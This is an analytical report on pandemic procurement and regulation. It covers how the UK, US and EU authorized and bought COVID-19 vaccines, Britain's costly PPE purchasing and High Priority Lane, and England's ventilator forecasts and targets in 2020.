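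The FDA also received trial data in stages, but it added steps that Britain did not take in public. Pfizer applied on 20 November. FDA scientists checked the company's analysis against individual participants' records and reviewed how it made the vaccine. They published their assessment on 8 December. Two days later the agency's outside advisers debated the vaccine in a public meeting and voted 17 to 4 in favor, with one abstention. The FDA authorized it the next day.

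More than 2,000 Americans a day were dying of COVID-19 by then, so three weeks was a serious delay. Companies had doses ready, and an earlier decision would have let nursing homes and hospitals start vaccinating sooner. But the first doses covered only a small part of the population, and officials hoped an open review would persuade more people to accept the vaccine later, though it is difficult to measure whether it did.

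The EU took longest. It chose a conditional marketing authorization, a license that places continuing obligations on the manufacturer, and granted it to Pfizer and BioNTech on 21 December. EU law let member states issue temporary authorizations, as Britain had, but they waited for the joint decision. The regulators finished within 19 days of one another, a short gap compared with the months each country then needed to obtain enough doses.

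### How many lives the vaccines saved

The most widely cited estimate of how many deaths the vaccines prevented comes from Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*. They modeled how the virus spread in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, and adjusted the model until it reproduced the recorded deaths. When they ran it again without vaccines, it produced 14.4 million more deaths between 8 December 2020 and 8 December 2021. When they used excess deaths instead, meaning all deaths above the normal number, the estimate rose to 19.8 million. Many countries miss COVID-19 deaths in their official counts, so the second figure is probably closer to the true number, although much of the excess-death data is itself estimated.

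Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues (2025), in *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024*, criticized earlier studies for relying on strong assumptions without accounting for the uncertainty. HealthDay (2025) reported their own estimate as about 2.5 million deaths prevented by October 2024, with a range of 1.4 to 4.0 million, or one for every 5,400 doses. This is far lower than the one-year estimate, even though it covers almost four years.

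Part of the gap comes from different assumptions about what would have happened without vaccines. Watson and colleagues assumed that people would have mixed as much as they did in 2021, when many countries were reopening because they had vaccines. Without vaccines, governments would probably have kept or reimposed restrictions as hospitals filled up. This makes the estimate too high as a forecast of deaths, though the restrictions would have done harm of their own.

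Slower transmission explains only part of the gap between the two estimates. Watson and colleagues attributed 15.5 million of their 19.8 million averted deaths to the direct protection of vaccinated people, which is still six times the total from Ioannidis and colleagues. The two groups must therefore disagree mainly about how many unprotected people would have caught the virus and how many of those would have died.

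The UK inquiry cites a study that allows a rough check. The study credits the vaccines with saving almost 450,000 lives in England and more than 25,000 in Scotland by March 2023. If that is right and the worldwide total was 2.5 million, England and Scotland, with less than 1 percent of the world's people, accounted for nearly a fifth of the lives saved. That share is hard to believe, even though their populations are relatively old and were vaccinated early, so either the British study is much too high or the global estimate is too low. It seems safe to say that the vaccines saved several million lives, but the upper end remains uncertain.

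All these studies compare vaccines with no vaccines. For the first year of vaccination, that comparison also measures the value of speed, because on a normal timetable there would have been no vaccine by the end of 2021. Poorer countries came close to having none anyway. By December 2021, about 69 percent of people in high-income countries were fully vaccinated, compared with less than 4 percent in low-income ones.

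### Whether the capability survived

In 2021 the G7 governments backed a goal of having a vaccine ready for authorization and large-scale production within 100 days of recognizing a new pandemic threat. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund for vaccine research, leads the effort. Moderna's phase 3 trial alone took longer than that, 126 days, to produce its main result. To meet the goal, developers would have to test prototype vaccines against related viruses in advance, and regulators would have to accept earlier evidence of protection, such as antibody levels.

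The United States has since cut its support for mRNA, the fastest of the COVID-19 vaccine technologies. In August 2025 its health department announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects, worth nearly $500 million, at the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, the agency that had funded Moderna in 2020. Months earlier the department had canceled its support for Moderna's bird flu vaccine. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that mRNA vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections and that mutations can make them ineffective. He said the money would go to other approaches, including whole-virus vaccines.

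He was right that mRNA vaccines protected less well against catching COVID-19 as the virus changed. But so did other vaccines based on the original spike, and mRNA vaccines are among the quickest to update. Manufacturers have to grow the virus before they can make a whole-virus vaccine, and GAO found that avoiding this step saved time in 2020. Private companies can continue the mRNA research, but governments are the only reliable customers for a vaccine against an outbreak that may never come.

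Britain had no capacity to make mRNA vaccines before the pandemic, as the civil servant Alexandra Jones confirmed to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025). Moderna has since opened a factory in Oxfordshire. Hallett's *Module 4 Report*, published on 16 April 2026, still called for a standing panel of pharmaceutical experts to oversee the country's readiness to develop, buy and make vaccines. "We must not allow it to wither," she said of the capability Britain had when the pandemic began. In its first reply, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), the government listed manufacturing and research investment among the areas for further work and promised to consider her recommendations.

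## Buying vaccines: the UK Vaccine Taskforce and the European Union

Britain authorized Pfizer's vaccine 19 days before the EU did and soon pulled far ahead in vaccinations. Early in 2021 Britain had vaccinated more than 10 in every 100 people, while Denmark, then the fastest EU country, had reached 3.6, according to *Why has the EU been so slow to roll out a Covid vaccination programme?* by Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels. Bruegel identified supply as the central problem. Many EU countries had vaccination centers ready but too little vaccine.

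### How Britain built its buyer

The British government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, set up the Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020. The government worried that the civil service did not know enough to secure vaccines quickly, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020). The taskforce belonged to the business department and drew its roughly 200 staff from the civil service, the army, universities and industry. In May the prime minister appointed Kate Bingham, a biotechnology venture capitalist, to chair it for six months.

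Bingham reported directly to the prime minister, but she could not commit public money. A panel of four ministers, from the health and business departments, the Treasury and the Cabinet Office, approved every vaccine deal and any manufacturing spending above £70 million. The Treasury agreed to a £5.2 billion business case in July, according to the UK government's *A review of the Vaccine Taskforce* (2023). Because the taskforce had its own budget and panel, it did not have to take each deal through several departments in turn.

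The UK Vaccine Taskforce started with about 190 vaccines in development. Its specialists ruled out those that could not begin human trials in 2020, shortlisted 23 and began detailed checks on 12. It preferred Pfizer's vaccine to Moderna's at first because Moderna was likely to deliver up to four months later. In its end-of-year report, the Taskforce (2020) explained that competitive tendering made little sense because each company was the only source of its unproven product. Britain was also a smaller customer than the United States or the EU, so it offered companies other things they needed, such as help with factories and clinical trials. By mid-November the Taskforce had negotiated seven deals.

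The speed weakened accountability. The National Audit Office found that Bingham set the strategy but answered to neither of the departments involved. An official was responsible for the taskforce's performance, but the government did not define that responsibility exactly until November, after most of the deals. Ministers' control over spending limited the danger. Still, the due diligence reports had no common scoring system, so it is hard to check why one vaccine made the list and another did not.

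### How the EU built its buyer

The European Commission, the EU's executive, had no power to buy vaccines for the member states when the pandemic began. An existing scheme let countries buy medical supplies together, but it was designed to help them prepare between crises and was too slow for an emergency. In April 2020 the member states amended the EU's emergency support rules so that the Commission could negotiate on their behalf. The Commission told the European Court of Auditors that it had no vaccine strategy at that point. It began looking into candidate vaccines late that month, without a mandate from the member states.

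Germany, France, Italy and the Netherlands formed their own vaccine alliance in May, and on 13 June AstraZeneca announced a deal with them for up to 400 million doses. Five days later, the Commission and negotiators from the member states took over that deal for all 27 countries.

Under the new system, a steering board with one representative per country oversaw the negotiations and approved contracts. A smaller team from seven countries (Germany, Spain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden) negotiated alongside Commission officials. In practice, representatives of two of these countries handled each company. The board included heads of national medicines agencies, but members did not need particular expertise, and the Commission had not worked out which skills the negotiators would need. The British and American teams included specialists in supply chains and logistics.

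This gap mattered because manufacturing turned out to be the hardest part. The EU negotiators settled price, volume and liability in informal talks without examining the companies' factories and suppliers. The formal tender that followed did score production capacity, but it gave companies only 10 days to respond, and the scores poorly predicted which companies would deliver. Four of the six companies that signed in 2020 received full marks for their capacity in the EU. The Commission set up a team to deal with production problems in February 2021, eight months after it started buying.

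Britain could have joined the EU scheme, since it was still in the transition period after Brexit. It declined because it would have had no say over the choice of vaccines or the main contract terms, and would have had to give up its own negotiations.

### The odds on seven vaccines

The taskforce's business case gave each candidate a 5 to 10 percent chance of proving safe and effective. This is the reasoning behind a portfolio approach. If seven candidates succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success is 1 minus the chance that all seven fail:

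- at 5 percent each, 1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30 percent
- at 10 percent each, 1 − 0.90⁷ ≈ 52 percent

Officials estimated in June 2020 that Britain had a 26 to 77 percent chance of getting a successful vaccine developed, delivered on schedule and deployed. The National Audit Office does not explain how they got these figures. But if each candidate's success is independent of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 26 percent for six candidates at 5 percent each and 77 percent for 14 candidates at 10 percent each. Fourteen was the largest number the department then planned to pursue, so officials may well have assumed independence.

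The candidates were not independent, because they all relied on an immune response to the same virus, mainly to its spike protein. Most also shared a technology with another candidate. Pfizer and Moderna used mRNA, AstraZeneca and Janssen used a harmless virus, and Novavax and the Sanofi-GSK partnership used proteins. Only Valneva's vaccine was made from the whole inactivated virus.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that there was a 20 percent chance that the spike was a good target, and that if it was, each of the seven vaccines had a 50 percent chance of working. Each candidate would still have a 10 percent chance, but the chance of at least one success would be 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁷), or about 20 percent instead of 52 percent. Adding more vaccines would barely help, because they would all fail if the target was wrong. Spreading the orders across four technologies protected Britain against the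 failure of a technology, but much less against a bad target.

Shared risks also make it more likely that every candidate works. The MHRA eventually authorized all seven vaccines. If each had an independent 10 percent chance, the probability of that was one in 10 million, compared with one in 640 in the example above. Even one in 640 is low enough to suggest that 5 to 10 percent was too pessimistic for candidates that specialists had already picked from a much larger field. But only four of the seven had authorization by mid-2021, when Britain most needed doses, and the other three followed in 2022.

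The purchases made sense even at the pessimistic odds. The taskforce expected the seven deals to cost £3.7 billion, and it put the pandemic's cost to the British economy at £20.8 billion a month. A 20 percent chance of avoiding one month of that loss would be worth about £4.2 billion. A vaccine could not have ended the loss immediately, but Britain also would not have paid the full price for vaccines that failed. By 8 December it had agreed to upfront payments of £914 million in its first five contracts. If a vaccine was not approved, Britain could recover the whole upfront payment under one contract and part of it under two others.

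Britain had arranged 357 million doses for about 67 million people, far more than it needed once vaccines succeeded. Carroll, Van Tam and colleagues (2024), in *Learnings from the vaccines taskforce*, describe the over-ordering as deliberate insurance against failure. Several of them worked for the taskforce, so they are not neutral, but the size of the orders supports their account. The government later canceled the Valneva contract, cut the Sanofi-GSK order from 60 million doses to 7.5 million and donated all its Janssen doses. It also invested £127 million in a factory in Braintree that it never needed for COVID-19 vaccines.

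### Signing dates and terms

The size of Britain's lead over the EU depends on whether one counts preliminary agreements or only binding contracts. Britain reached a preliminary deal with Pfizer on 20 July 2020, nearly four months before the EU's contract, but signed its own binding contract only in October. Britain had almost no lead with Moderna. The table shows each buyer's earliest agreement and its contract, where the two differ.

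| Vaccine | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| AstraZeneca | 17 May 2020: first agreement; August: contract for 100 million doses | 13 June 2020: four-country deal; August: contract for 300 million, option on 100 million |
| Pfizer/BioNTech | 20 July: first agreement; October: contract for 40 million | November: contract for 200 million, option on 100 million |
| Sanofi-GSK | 29 July: first agreement for 60 million | September: option on 300 million |
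| Janssen | 14 August: first agreement for 30 million | October: contract for 200 million, option on 200 million |
| Novavax | 14 August: first agreement; October: contract for 60 million | August 2021: contract for 100 million, option on 100 million |
| Valneva | September: contract for 60 million | November 2021: contract for 24 million, option on 36 million |
| Moderna | November: contract for 7 million | December: contract for 80 million, option on 80 million |

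The EU also ordered 225 million doses from CureVac, a German company that later withdrew its vaccine.

Bruegel argued that the EU had ordered too few vaccines too late. The criticism of timing holds up better than the criticism of quantity. By December 2020, the EU had firm orders for about 0.6 doses per person of the two mRNA vaccines and options on another 0.4, while Britain had firm orders for 0.7. The gap was larger for AstraZeneca's vaccine, of which Britain had ordered 1.5 doses per person and the EU about 0.7.

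The contract terms also differed. Four of Britain's first five contracts gave it some form of priority over other customers, although in one that priority applied only to the initial order and in another only to doses made in Britain. None of the EU's eight advance purchase agreements explicitly gave it priority if demand exceeded supply. Most delivery schedules in its contracts were provisional, and four of its 11 contracts stated that the company was not liable for late delivery. The EU obtained stronger terms in 2021, including discounts for late doses, when it knew more about what could go wrong and vaccines were less scarce.

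### The AstraZeneca dispute

Britain and the EU signed their final contracts with AstraZeneca a day apart in late August 2020, but the British contract built on an arrangement made months earlier. The government had funded Oxford University's vaccine research since 2016, and when Oxford chose AstraZeneca as its commercial partner on 30 April, their agreement provided for British access to the vaccine. The government also committed £65 million that month to a British supply line, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *The EU and UK's AstraZeneca Tug of War* (2021). The institute describes the agreement that followed in May as binding, but the government's own review calls it heads of terms, an outline for a later contract.

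Whatever its legal status, the early agreement gave factories time to prepare. In February, before the taskforce existed, an industry group had begun working on how to scale up production of the Oxford vaccine. The taskforce then paid for larger bioreactors at Oxford Biomedica, which made the active ingredient, and reserved capacity at a plant in Wales to fill the vials. AstraZeneca's chief executive later pointed out that Britain had signed three months before the EU and that its factory had started earlier. Biological production often yields less than planned at first, so three extra months to fix problems could matter more than the terms of a contract.

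On 4 December 2020 AstraZeneca told the Commission that it would miss its target for early 2021. It then delivered 30 million doses to the EU in the first quarter instead of 120 million. The missing 90 million would have given a first dose to a fifth of the EU's population.

The Tony Blair Institute argued that the EU had signed a weaker contract than Britain. English law would hold AstraZeneca to the exact wording, while under Belgian law the EU could insist only on good faith and "best reasonable efforts". The institute added that the EU had waived its right to sue over delays. A legal analysis in The Conversation countered that both contracts contained a best-efforts clause, and that promising the same doses to another customer did not excuse AstraZeneca from its obligations to the EU. On this reading, the company favored Britain because breaking the British contract would have cost it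 more.

The Brussels court largely supported the second view of the EU's rights. In June 2021 it ruled that AstraZeneca had intentionally breached the contract by not using its plants in Oxford and the Netherlands to supply the EU. It ordered the company to deliver 50 million doses by 27 September or pay €10 for each missing dose.

But the ruling came after the worst shortage. In September the EU dropped its claims for compensation in return for a firmer delivery schedule until March 2022. It is also unclear how much more a breach of the British contract would have cost AstraZeneca. The European Court of Auditors found no penalties for late delivery in any of Britain's first five contracts, and the clauses that the Tony Blair Institute interpreted as penalties were redacted. Britain's priority rights and working supply chain explain the outcome better than the supposed penalties.

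### Vaccinations through 2021

The MHRA authorized AstraZeneca's vaccine on 30 December 2020, and Britain began using it on 4 January 2021. The EU authorized it on 29 January. The British government's review lists the UK authorization under 2 December, but that was the date for Pfizer's vaccine, and two weeks later the National Audit Office still counted only one approved vaccine.

The EU's deliveries lagged behind those in the United States too. Arroyo, Del Giovane and colleagues, in *The EU Vaccines Strategy*, measured when each country had received enough doses to give 10 percent of its people one each, and then enough for everyone to have one. The United States passed these marks in weeks 3 and 19 of 2021. Most EU countries took up to eight weeks to reach the first and about half a year to reach the second.

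Lost confidence in AstraZeneca's vaccine made the EU's shortage worse but did not cause it. The Tony Blair Institute claimed in March 2021 that the real problem was not supply but this loss of confidence, which was leaving doses unused. France had used 1.4 million of its 2.7 million doses and Germany 1.8 million of 3.4 million. Their unused doses came to 2.9 million, while the shortfall was 90 million.

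Extra deliveries from Pfizer helped the EU catch up. By the end of 2021 companies had delivered almost 952 million doses to EU countries, which had administered 739 million, or about 1.7 per person. Britain had administered about 2 per person, with roughly 132 million vaccinations given that year, according to Healthcare Management's *Covid vaccine 'an extraordinary feat' but trust must be rebuilt, inquiry finds*. In England, 85 percent of adults had received two doses by the end of October, according to the National Audit Office's *The roll out of the COVID-19 vaccine in England*. The EU reached 80 percent of adults by the end of December. By then some countries had more vaccine than willing recipients, so purchasing did not explain all of the remaining gap.

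Catching up made the EU dependent on one supplier. In May 2021 it signed a contract with Pfizer for 900 million doses, with an option on 900 million more. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had held the preliminary talks herself, without the negotiating team. The auditors asked for records of those talks and received none. Arroyo and colleagues also criticize the secrecy and note that member states had to buy more doses than they needed.

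### What the EU gained by waiting

The European Court of Auditors puts the EU's average price at about €15 per dose and Britain's at about £10, or less than €12, although defenders of the EU's approach say it secured lower prices. The comparison is rough because a larger share of Britain's order was AstraZeneca's vaccine, which the company sold without profit during the pandemic. The EU may have paid less than Britain for the same product in some of its 2020 contracts, but any saving would have been small compared with the cost of a longer lockdown.

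The EU also insisted that companies remain legally liable for harm caused by their vaccines. The United States had given them immunity, and Britain had agreed to cover claims against them, without a cap in four of its first five contracts. People in the EU could still sue the manufacturer, but if they won, the member state would usually pay the compensation and the company's legal costs, unless the company had been grossly negligent or had broken manufacturing rules. Bruegel blames the argument over liability for some of the delay, which seems hard to justify when governments would still have paid most of the costs.

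The best defense of the EU's joint buying is that it prevented a bidding war. The Commission allocated early doses by population, so Malta did not have to outbid Germany. Arroyo and colleagues consider this the strategy's main success, and Bruegel thinks many member states could not have obtained faster deliveries alone. The four-country alliance might have served its own members sooner, but probably at the expense of the other 23. This is a good reason to have a joint buyer, but it does not explain why the buyer started two months after Britain's or why it lacked manufacturing experts.

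Britain's success also depended on the EU. No factory in Britain made Pfizer's vaccine. Of the 32 million doses Britain had administered by spring 2021, about 21 million came from EU plants and 5 million from India, according to The Conversation. Arroyo and colleagues give a lower figure of 10.9 million doses exported from the EU to Britain. Their figure comes from the export licensing scheme the EU introduced on 30 January, so it leaves out earlier shipments. The EU could have used that scheme to keep the doses, but it blocked only one shipment in total.

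Part of Britain's lead therefore came from other buyers getting their doses later. A priority clause gets one customer its doses sooner without producing more of them, and it gives no advantage if every customer has one. Britain's early spending on factories, by contrast, added to the world's supply. Oxford Biomedica eventually made the active ingredient for more than 76 million doses.

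## Buying masks, gowns and gloves in early 2020

Britain bought vaccines earlier than the EU, but it bought PPE late and wasted about two thirds of the money. PPE should have been easier to buy than vaccines, because masks, gowns and gloves were cheap, ordinary goods, and Britain already had a stockpile of PPE and contracts to refill it.

### The stockpile and the contracts to refill it

The British government created its stockpile of protective equipment after the swine flu pandemic of 2009–10. It was planning for another flu pandemic, so it wanted 15 weeks of supplies, for use only in hospitals and only with patients who had symptoms. Care homes and family doctors were supposed to buy their own. But people without symptoms also spread the coronavirus, so staff needed protection around far more people than the government had planned for, and care homes needed it as urgently as hospitals.

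The stockpile fell short even of this plan. In October 2019 England had only 22 percent of its target for aprons and 24 percent for gloves, according to Hallett. It had no gowns until February 2020, when buying began. Expert advisers had recommended in June 2019 that 20 million be bought, but the board responsible didn't discuss this until October. Much of the existing stock was too old. Of the 3.8 million high-filtration masks in England in January 2020, officials expected only 1.3 million to be usable by April. Wales had none in date. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, learned the details in February, when he asked for them.

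The government also had "just-in-time" contracts, under which suppliers would deliver PPE in an emergency, because these cost less than storing more. Supply Chain Coordination Ltd, the state-owned company that bought for English hospitals, activated them on 31 January 2020, the day after WHO declared an emergency. But the suppliers couldn't deliver, and nobody had prepared a backup. China normally made 40 to 60 percent of the world's masks, aprons, coveralls and eye protection, and it needed them at home, while other countries were restricting exports.

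On 10 March the head of England's health service asked a colleague to investigate why hospitals were not receiving their orders. The health department agreed its first emergency PPE contract on 22 March, 51 days after the company had activated the old contracts. By then government analysts expected England to run out of aprons and some masks in less than two weeks. Officials had acted early but then took weeks to replace a solution that had failed, as happened with the CDC's test kits.

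### Sorting 25,000 offers

The department's new buying operation, the PPE Cell, brought together civil servants, health service staff and soldiers. Few of the buyers knew anything about PPE. Andy Wood, one of the cell's leaders, recalled that on his first day, 21 March, his team was told to buy as much as it could because people were dying.

Two days later, Cabinet Office officials warned the health department not to appeal to the public for PPE without a proper system for sorting the replies. Hancock and Boris Johnson, the prime minister, decided to go ahead. The government opened an online portal on 30 March, and Hancock made a public appeal on 10 April. About 15,000 suppliers made 25,000 offers in 15 weeks.

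Each offer had to go through eight teams in turn, so even good ones took weeks. On one day in May, about 9,000 offers were waiting or under assessment. Officials had rejected another 7,000, were negotiating over 371, and were awarding contracts for three.

Hancock told the inquiry that the appeal was right because any additional offer was worth having. Gareth Rhys Williams, the government's chief commercial officer, suspected that it had produced very little compared with talking directly to industry. The results of UK Make, the team responsible for British production, support his view. UK Make picked manufacturers that already worked with similar materials, such as plastic bag makers that could switch to aprons, and received its first aprons 25 days after it was formed. Each of its groups handled one type of product and took a manufacturer through all eight steps. The PPE Cell adopted this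 arrangement in July, after the worst of the shortage.

Scotland also invited offers of PPE, but only one led to a contract. Its health service already had a central buyer with long-standing suppliers. That buyer awarded 96 new PPE contracts during the pandemic and received the goods under all of them. Scotland needed much less PPE than England, which made buying easier, but in April its central buyer still had less than one day's supply of long-sleeved gowns.

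### The High Priority Lane

Because of the backlog, officials created a separate route for offers referred by ministers, members of parliament and other prominent people. They called it the VIP Lane until April 2020 and then the High Priority Lane. The aim was to find the most credible offers quickly, and ministers were pressing officials to deal with them.

An established manufacturer deserves more attention from a buyer than a stranger with no record of making PPE. But an introduction from a politician is mainly evidence of a political connection. Hallett found that officials sometimes treated the referrer's status and relationship with the supplier as relevant to awarding a contract. Emails from the time show that junior staff were under considerable pressure to move such offers along. David Williams, a senior official who approved contracts, said that none of this had affected his decisions.

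Hallett found no evidence of corruption by ministers or officials, and no cronyism or corruption in the final decisions to award contracts. She did find that some suppliers received favorable treatment, and in her statement on the report she attributed this simply to their connections with the government. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 ‘In Brief’ summary* (2026) attributes the lane to a lack of readiness rather than bad intentions, but concludes that the government should never have set it up.

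These findings are compatible because a quicker hearing was itself an advantage. The National Audit Office reported in November 2020 that 47 of the 493 suppliers in the lane (about 10 percent) had won contracts, compared with 104 of the 14,892 outside it (0.7 percent). The difference is not an exact measure of favoritism, since some of the referred companies may have been better suppliers. But a good company outside the lane could lose its chance just by waiting. In January 2022, a High Court judge ruled that the lane had broken the duty to treat suppliers equally, although she thought the two companies in that case would probably have won contracts anyway.

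One chapter of the inquiry's report will remain unpublished under a restriction order until any criminal proceedings are over. It deals with PPE Medpro, which won two PPE contracts. In October 2025 the High Court ordered the company to repay about £122 million for surgical gowns that it had not shown to be sterile. This was a civil judgment for breach of contract and made no finding of fraud.

### From contract to hospital

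Emergency rules let the government award contracts without competition, which saved weeks. It still had to publish the details within 30 days, but the health department missed this deadline for 504 of the 535 such PPE contracts it awarded up to 7 October 2020. Officials were busy, and their records were scattered across several computer systems. The delays made it harder for outsiders to compare prices or spot unusual terms.

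Regulators cut the average approval time for masks from about 12 weeks to two at the start of the pandemic. In April, senior officials asked buyers to accept more risk in their checks because they could lose offers if checks took too long. Some sellers exploited this by forging safety certificates or inventing the laboratories that supposedly issued them. Inspectors at ports and airports checked 40.1 million items in an operation that removed four tonnes of PPE, but the product safety regulator acknowledged that large amounts of potentially unsafe equipment had still entered the market.

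The government lost much of the time it had saved by buying quickly, because items had to be inspected before staff could use them. By 9 April about 4.5 million items were waiting for inspection at a warehouse in Daventry, in central England. By December only 42 percent of the 30 billion items that the government held or expected had passed quality checks.

Hallett also found problems with 56 percent of the contracts made through the team buying in China, compared with 29 percent of those made through UK Make. Chinese gowns cost £1.18 less on average, but Chinese masks cost £0.91 more. These comparisons are rough because the products and purchase dates differed. British factories could supply little in the first weeks. Their capacity reached 30 percent of expected demand in July and 70 percent in December, and they made no gloves.

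Distributing protective equipment was as hard as buying it. England kept its pandemic stockpile in one warehouse in Merseyside, packed for long-term storage, so workers had to move whole pallets to other centers and divide them up. The normal system served 226 hospital trusts, the organizations that run England's public hospitals. Adding care homes, family doctors and others raised the number of destinations to about 58,000. The army helped plan the deliveries, and a second logistics company opened a warehouse in Daventry.

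### How orders grew out of proportion

Between March and June 2020, the health department and Supply Chain Coordination Ltd bought 38.2 billion items of PPE, about 680 for every person in England. The buyers didn't know how much hospitals were using. Most hospitals had no electronic stock system and sent in estimates on spreadsheets. The consultants who calculated how much to buy chose high figures, because running out would be worse than having some left over.

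Even an accurate estimate of use can lead to excessive orders further up a supply chain, because a small change in what customers use becomes a larger change in orders at each stage. Economists call this the **bullwhip effect**.

Suppose a hospital uses 100 gowns a week and keeps two weeks' supply. When use rises to 110, its weekly order jumps from 100 to 130, because it needs 110 to replace what it used and 20 to raise its reserve from 200 to 220. If its distributor follows the same rule, it orders 190, with 130 to replace what it shipped and 60 for its own reserve. The factory then applies the rule to that larger order.

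| Week | Hospital uses | Hospital orders | Distributor orders | Factory makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 110 | 130 | 190 | 370 |
| 3 | 110 | 110 | 70 | 0 |

A 10 percent rise in use has almost quadrupled production. A week later the factory stops production, although the hospital is using just as many gowns as before. Nobody in the example has panicked or made a mistake. In 2020 use rose by far more than 10 percent, and some hospitals also ordered more than they needed because they feared shortages.

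Long delivery times made over-ordering worse. If shipments take four weeks, a buyer who is short of 10 million gowns and checks only the warehouse each week will order the same 10 million four times. The PPE Cell had a similar problem. It generally did not record delivery schedules when it bought something, and until May it could not track when goods would arrive. Its teams also bought separately and sometimes bid against one another.

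Rising prices were another reason to buy immediately. Export prices for Chinese PPE rose by 32 to 1,252 percent, depending on the product. By June it was clear that the PPE Cell was buying far more than the country needed, and the Cell stopped looking for new suppliers at the end of the month.

Buying too much PPE and paying too much for it were closely connected. In its accounts for 2020–21, the health department wrote off £8.7 billion of the value of its PPE, more than half of it because market prices had fallen below what it had paid. Part of what was called waste therefore came from buying usable equipment at peak prices, months before anyone needed it.

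### Germany, Taiwan and the United States

Germany avoided having to sort through offers by setting its terms in advance. In late March 2020 its health ministry offered to pay €4.50, before tax, for every high-filtration mask that met its standards and arrived by the end of April. Any supplier with at least 25,000 masks could accept. The ministry set no limit on the total, so it gave up control over how many masks it bought. It closed the offer on 8 April, after hundreds of suppliers had accepted.

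Many deliveries were late or, according to the ministry, defective. It refused to pay for them, and suppliers sued for sums that eventually exceeded €2 billion. Through this and other schemes, the ministry bought about 5.7 billion masks for €5.9 billion and distributed fewer than a third of them in Germany. Margaretha Sudhof, a former senior official, investigated the purchases for a later health minister. In her 2025 report, she criticized Jens Spahn, the minister in 2020, for pushing ahead against official advice and without the means to handle such large deliveries. Spahn replied that in an emergency, having masks had been more important than getting a good price.

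Taiwan controlled both the supply and the sale of masks. It banned mask exports on 24 January 2020 and soon began to buy its factories' entire output. The government paid for new production lines, and soldiers helped run factories. Daily production rose from about 2 million masks to 10 million by mid-March. From 6 February, residents could buy two masks a week at a fixed price by showing their health insurance card at a pharmacy. The cards let officials see where masks were going, and the ration removed most of the reason to hoard.

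Other countries could copy only part of Taiwan's success, because Taiwan already had mask factories and a single health insurance database, had few infections, and was rationing a simple product. Britain could have known how many gloves its hospitals were using, even though it could not have produced more by government order.

The United States, like Britain, had let its stockpile run down. It distributed about 85 million high-filtration masks during the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them. By commonly reported figures, it had about 12 million usable masks in early 2020, while officials estimated that a severe pandemic could require 3.5 billion in a year.

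### Was too much better than too little?

Defenders of the British purchases usually argue that wasting money on a surplus was better than a shortage that would have led to deaths. Hallett accepts much of this. She calls buying at risk "the right choice", because other countries could have bought the equipment first if the process had been slower. But she objects that with better planning, ministers would not have faced such a stark choice.

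The defense is convincing for late March and April, when some supplies would have lasted only days. It is weaker for May and June, when officials were starting to get usable data and the PPE Cell was still taking on new suppliers. It also doesn't cover the 3.86 billion items that the department classified as unfit to send to health and care services, because those did nothing to prevent a shortage.

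There were also ways to protect staff without buying as much. Before the pandemic, about a fifth of the health service's surgical gowns and drapes were reusable. In April 2020 the laundry industry offered to supply more and spent months talking to officials, but never received a contract. A larger stockpile would have helped most, since it would have let the government wait for prices to fall. Storage costs money and some stock will always expire, but a government can limit the waste by sending older items to hospitals while they are still usable.

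Hallett recommends a stockpile that would last the whole health and care system at least three months, spread over many sites and with almost no expired stock. She also wants emergency buying systems that sort offers automatically, simpler rules for equipment, trained reserve buyers and, within three years, digital systems that show what hospitals are using and what is on the way. In early 2025 an order for gloves was taking 12 months to arrive, and that September the stockpiles in England, Wales and Northern Ireland were still below target. The government published a new preparedness strategy in March 2026, but some of its improvements to the stockpile may not arrive until 2030.

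## Emergency ventilators and field hospitals

British officials feared running out of ventilators as well as masks and gowns, and were buying all three in the same weeks. A ventilator assists or replaces a patient's breathing by pushing air and oxygen into the lungs. By August 2020 Britain had more than 30,000 ventilators, and England had set up seven emergency hospitals with room for about 9,000 beds. Most of the new ventilators went into storage, and the emergency hospitals together held at most 113 patients at once during the first wave.

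### The forecasts and the targets

England's health service had no central register of its ventilators, so in late February it asked hospitals to count them. By 6 March they had found about 7,400, including machines from ambulances and children's wards, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into how government increased the number of ventilators* (2020). The health service had just estimated that England might need 12 times as many.

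| Date in 2020 | Ventilator beds England might need for COVID-19 patients |
|---|---|
| 12 February | Up to 59,000 |
| 1 March | Up to 90,000 |
| 17 March | Up to 138,000; main planning scenario 11,300 |
| 24 March | Up to 17,500 by 13 April |
| 8 April | Up to 5,100 by 13 April, 6,200 in early May |
| 14 April | 2,849 in use (actual figure) |

The high estimates were worst cases for planning and depended on how people behaved. The model that produced 138,000 on 17 March also gave a range of 2,400 to 11,300, assuming 75 percent compliance with social distancing. The estimates were also very sensitive to timing. A week later, officials were assuming that demand doubled every three days, or grew about 25-fold in two weeks (2^(14/3) ≈ 25). At that rate, a forecast that put the peak three days too late would be double the correct figure.

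The first target came from the high estimates. On 12 March officials set out to get 30,000 more ventilators by early April. Ministers were later told that nobody had expected to achieve this, and that the number was meant to "wake up the industry". On 15 April ministers adopted formal targets of 18,000 ventilators by the end of the month and 30,000 by the end of June. By then the first peak had just passed, and the latest forecast of demand was below the number of ventilators England already had. But ministers wanted a reserve for a second wave, which might require up to 72,000 ventilators, based on modeling in March, and they had already signed most of the contracts.

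On 14 April England had 2,938 empty ventilator beds, and officials knew of no patient who had needed a ventilator and not received one. By that week Britain had borrowed about 1,200 machines from the private sector but had received only about 600 new ones. Social distancing had reduced demand before most of the new equipment arrived.

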